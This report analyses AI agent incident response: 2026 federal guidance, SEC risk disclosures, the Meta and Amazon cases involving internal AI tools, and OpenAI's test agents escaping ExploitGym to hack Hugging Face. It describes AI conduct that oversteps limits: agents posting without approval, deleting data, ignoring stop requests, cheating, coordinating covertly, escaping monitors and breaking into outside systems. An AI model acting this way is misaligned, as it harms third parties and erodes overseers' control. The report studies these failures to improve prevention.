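The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 partly addresses this gap. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, it followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. Three of its ten practices concern telling others:

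- Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties.
- Practice 9 is to notify the government.
- Practice 10 is to share information publicly.

All ten are voluntary, so a company that ignores them breaks no law by doing so.

The three audiences need different information. An affected company needs to know quickly which machines the agent reached, what it read and which passwords it used. A government agency can compare reports and notice when agents from several developers exploit the same flaw. The public, including other developers, can learn how the agent got out. Publishing these details before the affected company has fixed its systems could help attackers, so it makes sense to coordinate with that company first.

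Practices 8 to 10 make up the last of the guidance's five stages, after recovery, but NIST, NSA and CISA want companies to apply the practices throughout an incident. A developer can therefore tell a victim while still shutting the agent down. The payroll company, for example, should not have to wait until the developer has repaired its test environment.

To prepare, companies should also set up a channel for affected third parties to report incidents to them, and include reporting in their drills. They should decide how to score the severity of control incidents and near misses. Some of the practices may apply only to more severe incidents, so a company's own severity score could affect whom it tells, unlike under the laws above.

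The guidance covers more kinds of events than the security laws do. A control incident can consist of an agent making unauthorized payments or contacting people outside the company, and it does not have to affect an outsider. In the social network case, the permission change would probably qualify if the agent had gone significantly beyond its task. Near misses also matter because they can reveal weaknesses in a company's controls before anyone is hurt (Hale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*).

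The document is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision, though its practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents. In the NSA (2026) announcement, the authoring agencies urge every organization that uses the technology to adopt these practices. The announcement would therefore clearly apply to a social network that uses a coding agent bought from another company, although the document itself is less clearly meant for such a company.

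Practice 9 may be awkward to follow with the existing forms. CISA updated its incident reporting form on November 9, and Mascellino reports that it now covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. The payroll company could choose hacking, but none of the four fits as neatly for the developer, whose own agent did the hacking without instructions. Companies that report voluntarily can ask CISA to keep the information from public disclosure under an existing program for critical infrastructure.

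Fear of creating legal duties may also discourage companies from sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority after the event, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others. It advises governments not to let sharing accidentally trigger reporting obligations. Describing near misses to competitors is useful, but developers would probably stop if each description led to a regulator's inquiry. However, a company could also call something information sharing to avoid a report it owes, so the rules need to define reportable incidents precisely, as the Forum also recommends.

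A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Johnson writes that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. If those monitors miss an escape, the victim may be the first to find out and may not know whom to call.

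### Whether the practices leave victims exposed

Ariel Parnes objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident detection and response for cloud systems. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the objection because companies that worry about becoming victims are its potential customers.

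The payroll case suggests that the objection is largely right about the law. The developer has few clear duties despite having good information, while the victim must meet firm deadlines without it. Voluntary practices don't help when the developer chooses to stay quiet or the victim doesn't know which developer's agent attacked it.

In its defense, the guidance is meant for the organizations that run the agents, and it does address victims in practice 8 and in the channel for outside reports. Victims also have general guidance already, such as NIST's SP 800-61, and much of it works whether the intruder is a person or an agent. The payroll company would still block the access, save its logs and replace stolen passwords.

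When an AI agent breaks into an organization's systems, it would also help the victim to know what task the agent had, whether other copies of it are still running, and whether the developer can shut them all down. An AI developer can often answer these questions, while a human intruder's employer usually can't. A law could require developers to notify any organization whose systems their agents entered without permission, within a day or two of finding out, and to hand over the relevant logs. This would be a smaller burden than many existing duties, since it would apply only after such an intrusion.

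For now, a victim in California has one other option, reporting to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 requires the office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, though most break-ins would not meet the definition. NIST lists sharing incident information as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

### What companies tell their investors

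Securities filings are one of the few places where companies must describe their AI risks publicly. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares those filings with real AI incidents.

The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. They used two language models to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

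For 1,901 of the incidents, the company had filings both before and after the event. The researchers checked whether the filings mentioned that type of risk at each point:

| Was the type of risk in the company's filings? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, a group that includes errors and attacks on AI systems, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to elections. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Neither of the filings the researchers compared mentioned that type of risk.

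This test concerns types of risk, so it is much easier to meet than a requirement to report incidents. A company passes if it warned that its AI might have security flaws, even if it never mentioned the flaw that caused the incident. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents, and only about 1% led a company to revise its risk warnings to refer to the incident.

The 50% figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell to 42% with seven broad categories, and was still 26% when a warning about any AI harm counted as a match. But almost half of the valid matches relied on a sentence about the company's AI in general, so a stricter test would have found less disclosure.

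None of this shows that the companies broke the law. Many of the incidents were probably immaterial to investors, and the law does not require companies to list every harm their products might cause. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that securities filings record risks to the companies but leave out much of the harm to other people. They suggest requiring companies to disclose both, or having public authorities hold companies accountable for harm to others, which would make that harm matter to investors too.

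More disclosure might not be enough. The study cites research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to put their safety records in financial filings, which suggests that publicity can change behavior. But it also reports that companies' cybersecurity warnings, once a fairly good sign of later breaches, became a weaker one after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include them whether or not they were especially exposed. AI warnings may also be becoming less informative. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

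The study also covers only incidents that became public. If a company graded an AI-caused leak SEV-1, fixed it and never announced it, the leak would not be in any of the three databases, so the true share of incidents that companies report could be even lower. The security incidents in the databases probably belong to the group that filings cover best. For instance, in its annual report of January 29, 2026, about two months before its Sev 1, Meta warned investors that "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" could occur.

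## The Meta and Amazon incidents involving internal AI tools

In March 2026, a Meta employee and an Amazon engineer separately followed bad advice from internal AI tools. The Meta employee exposed company and user data to colleagues, and the Amazon engineer helped cause a fault on the company's retail website. Three months earlier, an AI agent at Amazon had made a damaging change itself. In all three cases, the company mostly blamed the people involved.

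### Meta's Sev 1 of March 2026

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the Meta incident, using internal messages and Meta's own incident report. Meta confirmed it on March 18, according to VentureBeat, roughly a week after it happened. Together with later coverage, the report gives this sequence:

1. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum.
2. A software engineer had an in-house AI agent analyze the question. The agent was similar to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that act on a user's behalf.
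3. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer should have seen it, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).
4. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. TechCrunch identifies this person as the one who had asked the question.
5. The employee's actions let engineers see large amounts of company and user data that they had no authorization to see.
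6. The exposure ended after about two hours.

Meta graded the incident Sev 1, its second-highest level.

### Whether the agent changed anything itself

Press accounts conflict on what the agent did. The Information's report opens by blaming an agent for "taking action without approval", which could mean that it changed the permissions. VentureBeat goes further, saying that the agent had privileged access and valid credentials. It compares the incident to a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. But Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent did nothing except answer a question.

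The evidence favors Meta's version. In The Information's detailed account, the agent's unapproved action was posting on the forum. The Decoder and Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* also report that an employee acted on the advice, but both rely on the same original report, so they don't independently confirm it. VentureBeat gives no source for its claim about privileged access and acknowledges that nobody has published a forensic explanation. There is also no sign that someone tricked the agent.

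So the agent posted bad advice, and a person then took the step that exposed the data. Clayton's wording still slightly understates the agent's part, because posting on a company forum is also an action, and the engineer had not approved it.

The broader point of the confused-deputy comparison, that agents can misuse access they legitimately have, better fits an earlier case in which an agent caused the damage directly. In February, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's AI division, asked an OpenClaw agent to review her inbox and to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting emails and ignored three messages telling it to stop, so she had to rush to another device to halt it. Yue blamed context compaction, in which an agent condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for new text. Her instruction to ask first was apparently lost in the process. VentureBeat could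 not independently verify her account.

### What remains unknown about the Meta incident

Meta has not published its incident report, and the press coverage doesn't describe the advice, the change the employee made or the systems involved. It also omits how many users had their data exposed, how many engineers could see that data and how Meta noticed the problem.

Meta said that "no user data was mishandled", but it might not count it as mishandling if an engineer opened a record, realized it was off limits and closed it again. Engadget cites a source who said there was no evidence that anyone took advantage of the access or made the data public, but the strength of that claim depends on how complete Meta's logs are. Meta also told the Guardian that no user data was mishandled, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, so the newspaper's coverage doesn't independently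 confirm it.

According to Engadget, Meta's internal report mentioned unspecified issues besides the agent's advice that led to the breach. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that an employee told The Information that other security issues had contributed to the severity. If so, the Sev 1 partly reflects weaknesses that existed before the agent posted anything. One employee's mistake should not normally be enough to give the wrong engineers access to large amounts of user data.

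### Could a person have given the same advice?

Clayton argued that the agent had only posted inaccurate advice, which a human could also have done. A footer labeled the post as coming from a bot, and the employee who followed the advice showed in a reply in the thread that they knew this. In Clayton's view, an engineer who knew better or made other checks would have avoided the incident.

The Verge responded that a human might have tested the advice further, or used more judgment, before sharing it. This response is stronger because the agent posted its answer to the forum on its own, before the engineer, who had the technical knowledge to check it, could have caught the mistake. But it is unclear whether the engineer had planned to post the answer anyway, or would have noticed the error.

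Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that Meta's agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a human who trusted its output, and that most organizations are not planning for this. Kairinos has a product to sell, but his point matters for companies that try to make agents safe by restricting what they can change, because Meta's agent apparently changed only a forum thread.

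Even if a human could have given the same bad advice in any single incident, agents can cause more incidents by answering more questions. Suppose that colleagues answer 1,000 questions a week on a forum, that one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, and that readers catch nine in ten of those errors. The company can then expect one bad change every ten weeks. If agents raise the number of answers to 10,000 a week, with the same error rate and equally careful readers, it can expect one every week. These numbers are invented, and no published figures show how often Meta's agents give bad advice.

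Meta's argument is more convincing about the severity level than about the cause. The data would have been just as exposed if a colleague had written the post, so the incident would have deserved the same level. As for the cause, Meta had put the agent where employees go for answers they intend to use. Employees who read a cautionary footer still don't know which answers are wrong.

### The employee-tracking exposure of June 2026

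Three months later, Meta exposed a different set of data to its own staff. The data came from the Model Capability Initiative, a program that records employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screen content to train AI models to use computers. Meta had announced the program in April and made it mandatory for most staff.

According to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, a security notice on June 22 said anyone at Meta could access employee data in 45,000 Hive tables. Hive is software for storing and searching very large datasets. A table can hold a few rows or billions, so the number of tables gives little indication of how many people were affected.

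Rollet and Dixit (2026) reported in *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes*, based on a screenshot, that Meta graded this exposure Sev 2. They describe the scale as 0 to 5, with 0 the most severe, which confirms that Meta has a Sev 0, more severe than the grade it gave the March incident.

| | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Sev 1 | SEV 2 |
| Data | Company and user data | Employees' AI prompts, transcriptions, private conversations and performance data |
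| Who could see it | Engineers without authorization | Anyone at Meta |
| Duration | About two hours | Not reported |
| Role of AI | An agent's wrong advice led to the exposure | Meta collected the data to train AI, but no report names an AI system as a cause |
| Misuse | No evidence of any, according to a source | No indication of any, according to Meta |

The June incident exposed data, some of it very personal, to more people than the March incident did, but Meta rated it less severe. The most likely reason is that the March incident involved users' data. PagerDuty's SEV-1 condition likewise mentions only customers' data. The additional security issues in March could also explain the difference. The two incidents differ in too many other ways to conclude that Meta raised the severity by a level because an AI agent was involved.

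Despite the lower grade, Meta paused the whole program while it investigated, and its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the program had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. The reports on the March incident mention no comparable pause for the agent. Employee anger probably influenced Meta's response. The month before, more than 1,600 employees had signed a petition warning that collecting the data could lead to breaches and unauthorized disclosure.

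### Amazon's outage of December 2025

In the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, the AI agent made the damaging change itself, unlike in Meta's Sev 1. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS had suffered a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the system ran.

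Two ordinary safeguards, permission limits and a second person's approval, failed to stop the incident. AWS employees told the Financial Times that the company treated AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. Amazon said that this engineer had broader permissions than expected, so the agent did too. Engineers also normally needed a second person's approval for such a change, but none was required here.

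Amazon disputed the emphasis in a blog post, attributing the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyze their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption, which it called "brief" without giving a duration.

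Amazon is right that the permissions were essential to the incident. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower ones, and an engineer with the same role could have deleted it by hand. But the permissions don't explain why Kiro used such a drastic repair, when an engineer might have tried something less destructive first. Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Neither the article nor Amazon's post includes figures that would test this.

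No published source gives the outage a severity level. It would be a SEV 2 on Atlassian's scale and probably a SEV-3 on PagerDuty's. Duration alone would be a misleading measure of severity. An AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours, only two hours longer than this one, but took many customers' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, an AI chatbot that helps engineers write code. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Yet Amazon had earlier referred to "both instances" in a statement to the newspaper and said that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. A second incident probably did occur but had no effect outside the company.

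### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During the worst known outage, which lasted nearly six hours on March 5, customers could not complete purchases, check their accounts or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous software deployment, and the published accounts do not link this outage specifically to AI.

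An incident three days earlier, on March 2, is more clearly linked to AI. Customers saw incorrect delivery times when they added items to their carts. Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders and its website produced about 1.6 million errors, according to Business Insider's *Amazon orders 90-day reset after code mishaps cause millions of lost orders*. An internal review named the company's AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors. Since the headline puts the total at millions of lost orders, the March 2 incident probably accounted for a small part of them.

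Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, told staff about a string of Sev 1s. Roytburg writes that Sev 1 is Amazon's most severe level for incidents that take down important systems, so it ranks higher on Amazon's scale than a Sev 1 does on Meta's. A Sev 2 requires a rapid response to avoid an outage, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. None of the reports gives the severity level of the March 2 incident, the one with the best-documented AI contribution.

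Treadwell turned the weekly retail technology meeting on March 10 into a detailed review of the outages. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also said Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards for new uses of generative AI. The Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note, reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting.

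Amazon gave a much narrower account. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon concluded that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. This incident may well be the one on March 2, although Amazon did not give a date.

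Amazon's statement and the briefing note conflict partly because they cover different periods, and both could be accurate. The statement covers outages from a single week, while the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. The deletion is also ambiguous, since an editor might have removed the phrase because it was unsupported or because it was embarrassing.

The description "unrelated to AI" is harder to defend, because the engineer made the mistake after an AI tool turned an old wiki page into advice. A person reading the page directly might have noticed its date or another sign that it was old, which a confidently worded summary can leave out. Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, mocked Amazon for stressing that AI had not written the code. The tool was one cause of the incident, along with the old wiki page and the weak limits on the engineer's change.

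AI may also explain only part of the broader trend. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more Sev2s each day because of job cuts. Amazon disputed that the cuts had increased outages. The two explanations could overlap, since engineers with fewer experienced colleagues might depend more on an AI tool's advice. No public data separates the two effects.

### The approval rules Amazon changed

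Reports of Amazon's new rules are easy to confuse because they cover two parts of the company, and Amazon denies one of the rules.

| Part of Amazon | Reported rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, after the December outage | A colleague must review access to production systems, the ones that serve customers | Amazon confirmed it |
| Retail, March 2026 | Junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | The Financial Times saw it in the briefing note, but Amazon denies introducing such a rule |
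| Retail, March 2026 | For 90 days, changes to about 335 critical systems need two reviews and written documentation | Business Insider reported it from internal documents |

The 90-day rule, which Amazon called a "code safety reset", covers systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. According to NDTV, engineers must get both reviews and document the change before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* explains that the rule is meant to add "controlled friction" to risky changes while the company builds longer-term safeguards.

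As reported, the reset depends on how important the system is, not on whether an engineer used AI. Amazon could therefore impose it and still truthfully deny having new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. But the briefing note and the denial directly contradict each other on the senior-approval rule. Amazon may have planned the rule and dropped it, or the note may have described it badly.

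A rule based on the system being changed is probably better. Engineers would not have to decide whether a change counts as AI-assisted, which is difficult when the AI only gave advice. The engineer who relied on the old wiki might have written every line of the change. A second reviewer could still have caught the problem, unless the reviewer asked the same AI tool and got the same answer.

### Grading by harm when a person makes the change

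A grade based on harm suits the first hours of an incident like Meta's, because responders have to close off the data whether the bad advice came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual. The exposure was no less serious for having involved an employee who acted on the agent's advice, and Meta's second-highest grade is consistent with that.

The severity grade is a poor measure of how badly the AI tool failed, because the harm depends on what the person does next. If the employee at Meta had tested the agent's wrong answer first, no data would have been exposed and Meta would probably not have graded the incident, even though the agent would still have posted without approval. The employee's permissions matter too, since someone who could change only a test system would have done little damage with the same advice. A company that looks for faulty agents only among its most severe incidents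 will miss those whose mistakes were caught before they caused harm.

The label "user error" doesn't help much in finding incidents involving AI tools. Amazon used it both for an incident in which an engineer followed an AI tool's advice and for an outage in which an AI agent deleted an environment. The first problem calls for better sources and a check on the advice, while the second calls for tighter permissions and approval before the agent acts. If reviewers record both only as user error, an engineer searching the records later can't tell which fix would have worked.

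Amazon's review process partly makes up for this. Amazon says its Correction of Error reviews examine incidents regardless of their effect on customers, and the small December outage led it to require peer review for production access. GitLab guarantees a retrospective only for incidents at its top severity level. A company with that policy might never have held one for the failure of a cost-analysis tool in one region.

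## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI staff had noticed agents misbehaving three times in the previous seven weeks, and each time the company let the work continue or soon restarted it.

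The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack, so OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses in its products. A research model available only to OpenAI staff carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

The main source is the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. It gives this sequence, with times in UTC:

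| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training start leaving each other messages on an internal software server, and some reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices in late May. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads on-call staff to the agents. They advise that the test can continue. |
| July 4–6 | Heavy use by the agents takes the server down. Responders open a security incident and rebuild it. |
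| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation, and responders begin stopping the test |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |
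| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

### Three early signs

OpenAI had meant to keep most of these agents isolated from each other, and many of them off the internet. In late May, an internal team saw message-board activity and instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The report covers this in one sentence and does not identify the team or say whether the team told anyone.

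On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. The on-call responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and worked out that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. This diagnosis was accurate and came two weeks before the break-in, but the responders advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. The report gives no reason for this advice.

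The server failed late on July 4. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 the next day and had a rebuilt server online by 1:16 on July 6. Responders had found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the old one, so they removed the shared password and blocked the flaw the agents had used. On July 6, OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software.

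This was a quick and fairly thorough response to a compromised server, but it did not address the agents' behavior. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The rebuild erased the board only as a side effect. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight.

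The on-call staff knew about the message board on June 27, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Failing to act mattered more here, since staff had already seen and correctly described the behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the post that accompanied the technical report, mentions the late-May sighting, but its timeline leaves out the June 27 alert.

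### Why nobody escalated them

OpenAI explains that agents can behave in ways that do not fit "neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Recognizing such behavior may take people from its alignment, safety, security and training teams. A team that sees only part of the problem can reasonably assume that someone else is responsible for the rest.

The June 27 responders may also have been reassured to find that the suspicious network activity came from a test in which agents are supposed to hack, and not from an unknown intruder. However, the server the agents were hacking was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and not a target in the test.

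Stopping the test would have been less disruptive than most emergency measures, because no customer depended on it and OpenAI could have run it again later. The rule is to choose the higher grade when under-reacting would do much more harm than overreacting, so it favored a pause even if the responders thought serious harm unlikely.

On July 5, responders faced an outage and a compromised server, and fixed both. This was close to the mistake of grading an incident by its symptoms, because the underlying problem was the agents' behavior. That behavior would have looked much more serious to anyone who also knew about the late-May sighting and the June 27 alert.

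All three alerts (June 27, July 5 and July 19) came on weekends, when fewer people are usually around to give a second opinion. OpenAI does not say whether this affected its decisions. The break-in at Hugging Face also began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since arranged for a high-severity signal to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to Android Central's *OpenAI helps address a terrible AI security flaw following Hugging Face incident*.

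Pressure to finish the tests may have contributed too. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, concerned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible for OpenAI to release its models on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but unnamed workers gave the account of what followed. The warnings were about monitoring in general, so they don't explain the advice on June 27, though they suggest that staff knew delays would be unwelcome.

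### What the outside investigators could examine

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. OpenAI's own investigation process, its planned fixes and the events of May were out of scope. The period they could study included June 27, but nearly all the records they reviewed were from July 7 or later.

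Their report therefore has no findings on which employees knew what, or on who should have escalated. Almost all public information on those questions comes from OpenAI. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) argues that the limits of the investigation are more frightening than its results. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. That is a serious gap in a post-incident review, because nobody has explained the advice that was the most important decision in the case.

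According to the investigators, more than 50 agents found the new message board within a few hours of its first message. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway. A person or program reading that reasoning could easily have seen that something was wrong.

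OpenAI already had programs that read its models' written reasoning (chain-of-thought monitoring), but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, although OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. But the late-May sighting came more than six weeks before the break-in, and an earlier page would have helped only if whoever received it had stopped the test.

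METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that some of its decisions about the text were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

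### How OpenAI found the link

OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

After the Hugging Face break-in, agents turned back to OpenAI's internal systems, and on July 19 a monitoring tool detected unusual use of accounts associated with the software server. Responders had no reason at first to connect the alert with Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response and had found the name of OpenAI's server while investigating.

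If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that it was responsible. But Hugging Face had the server's name, so it might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI on its own.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found the link, and told the public the day after. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

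CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for details, and that Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena. EU reporting rules may not cover the research model, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Containment continued after OpenAI disclosed the incident. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models by July 23, and it stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. On July 29, it found and shut down another version that was still running.

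### No public severity grade

OpenAI has not published a severity grade for any stage of the case. The technical report says responders opened a "security incident" on July 5 but gives no level. Without that grade, outsiders cannot tell whether the responders underrated the incident or rated it highly and still missed the agents' role.

OpenAI has described the severity only in words. On July 21, it called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident". It later said the intrusion was the most severe activity of its kind that it had found from its models.

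The scale of OpenAI's response suggests a severity grade at or near the top. OpenAI describes a "whole-of-company response" with regular reports to executives. It brought in outside lawyers and the forensic firm CrowdStrike, and briefed the board committee that oversees safety and security. PagerDuty and GitLab reserve this kind of response for their top severity levels.

The published company scales would have worked poorly for grading the early signs. On GitLab's matrix, an outsider's control of a highly privileged service account is an S1. The agents had administrator-level control on July 5, but they belonged to OpenAI, so a responder could have decided that the definition didn't apply. Most of PagerDuty's conditions are about customers and the product, and OpenAI reports that the whole incident affected neither its customers' data nor its products. Grading the break-in by harm to OpenAI's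 customers would have put it near the bottom of the scale, because the harm was to Hugging Face.

### From a security issue to misalignment

When OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21, it filed the post under "Security" and called the event a security incident. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that many people in AI were worried about what the incident meant for AI safety. By September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* said that the company had first understood the case "primarily as a security issue" but now saw that misaligned strategies had driven it. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals or uses methods that its developer did not intend.

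The change was gradual, since the July 21 post already said that OpenAI needed to strengthen its models' alignment. The first description was not wrong either, because Hugging Face had to deal with an ordinary intrusion whatever the agents' motives.

But treating a case only as a security issue can lead to the wrong fix. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI closed one route out of the test environment. The agents found another within two days, because their approach to tasks they couldn't do hadn't changed. OpenAI later found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were from that group. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. A more secure test environment would help, but so would removing impossible tasks and training models to stop when they are stuck.

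The delay may also have worsened the model's behavior. OpenAI was still training the research model in May and June, while agents were using the first message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI says the training reinforced this improvised communication and probably helped the model come up with the idea of a message board more readily during the July test. If OpenAI had halted the training after the late-May sighting, the model might never have learned to communicate this way.

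OpenAI's first account needed other corrections. It called the research model "pre-release", but OpenAI said a week later that it had never planned to release the model. OpenAI also said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents did so mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had found their answers. A company's early statements about why an agent did something are therefore weaker evidence than its statements about which systems the agent entered.

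### OpenAI's changes to its incident response

The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post published the same day says they "should have". The post also says that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident.

OpenAI plans to centralize its response by adding a protocol for misalignment to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol is supposed to do four things:

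- set severity levels for signs of misalignment and the response that each level requires
- make sure that someone assesses and escalates such signs, whether a monitor or an employee notices them
- name the teams that must take part
- settle who can pause or stop work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart

The planned triggers for escalation include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. The behavior seen in late May would have met at least one of these. OpenAI has not published the severity levels, and in August it was still developing them.

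It has published some targets for its chain-of-thought monitors:

| Step | Target |
|---|---|
| Notify security and research staff after a monitor finds concerning activity | Within 30 minutes |
| Page staff about the most severe alerts | At any hour, every day |
| Pause the activity, unless the paged staff can show that the alert is a false positive | Within 30 minutes of the page |
| Shut down a test automatically if the paged staff don't respond | "A short period of time" (still in development) |

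The most useful change is that staff must now pause a test after a severe enough alert unless they can show that the alert is false. On June 27, the staff on call apparently asked whether they needed to stop the test, and decided that they didn't. That alert was real, so under the new rule they would have had to pause, provided that the alert had come through this system and someone had rated it severe enough. That rating depends on the unpublished levels.

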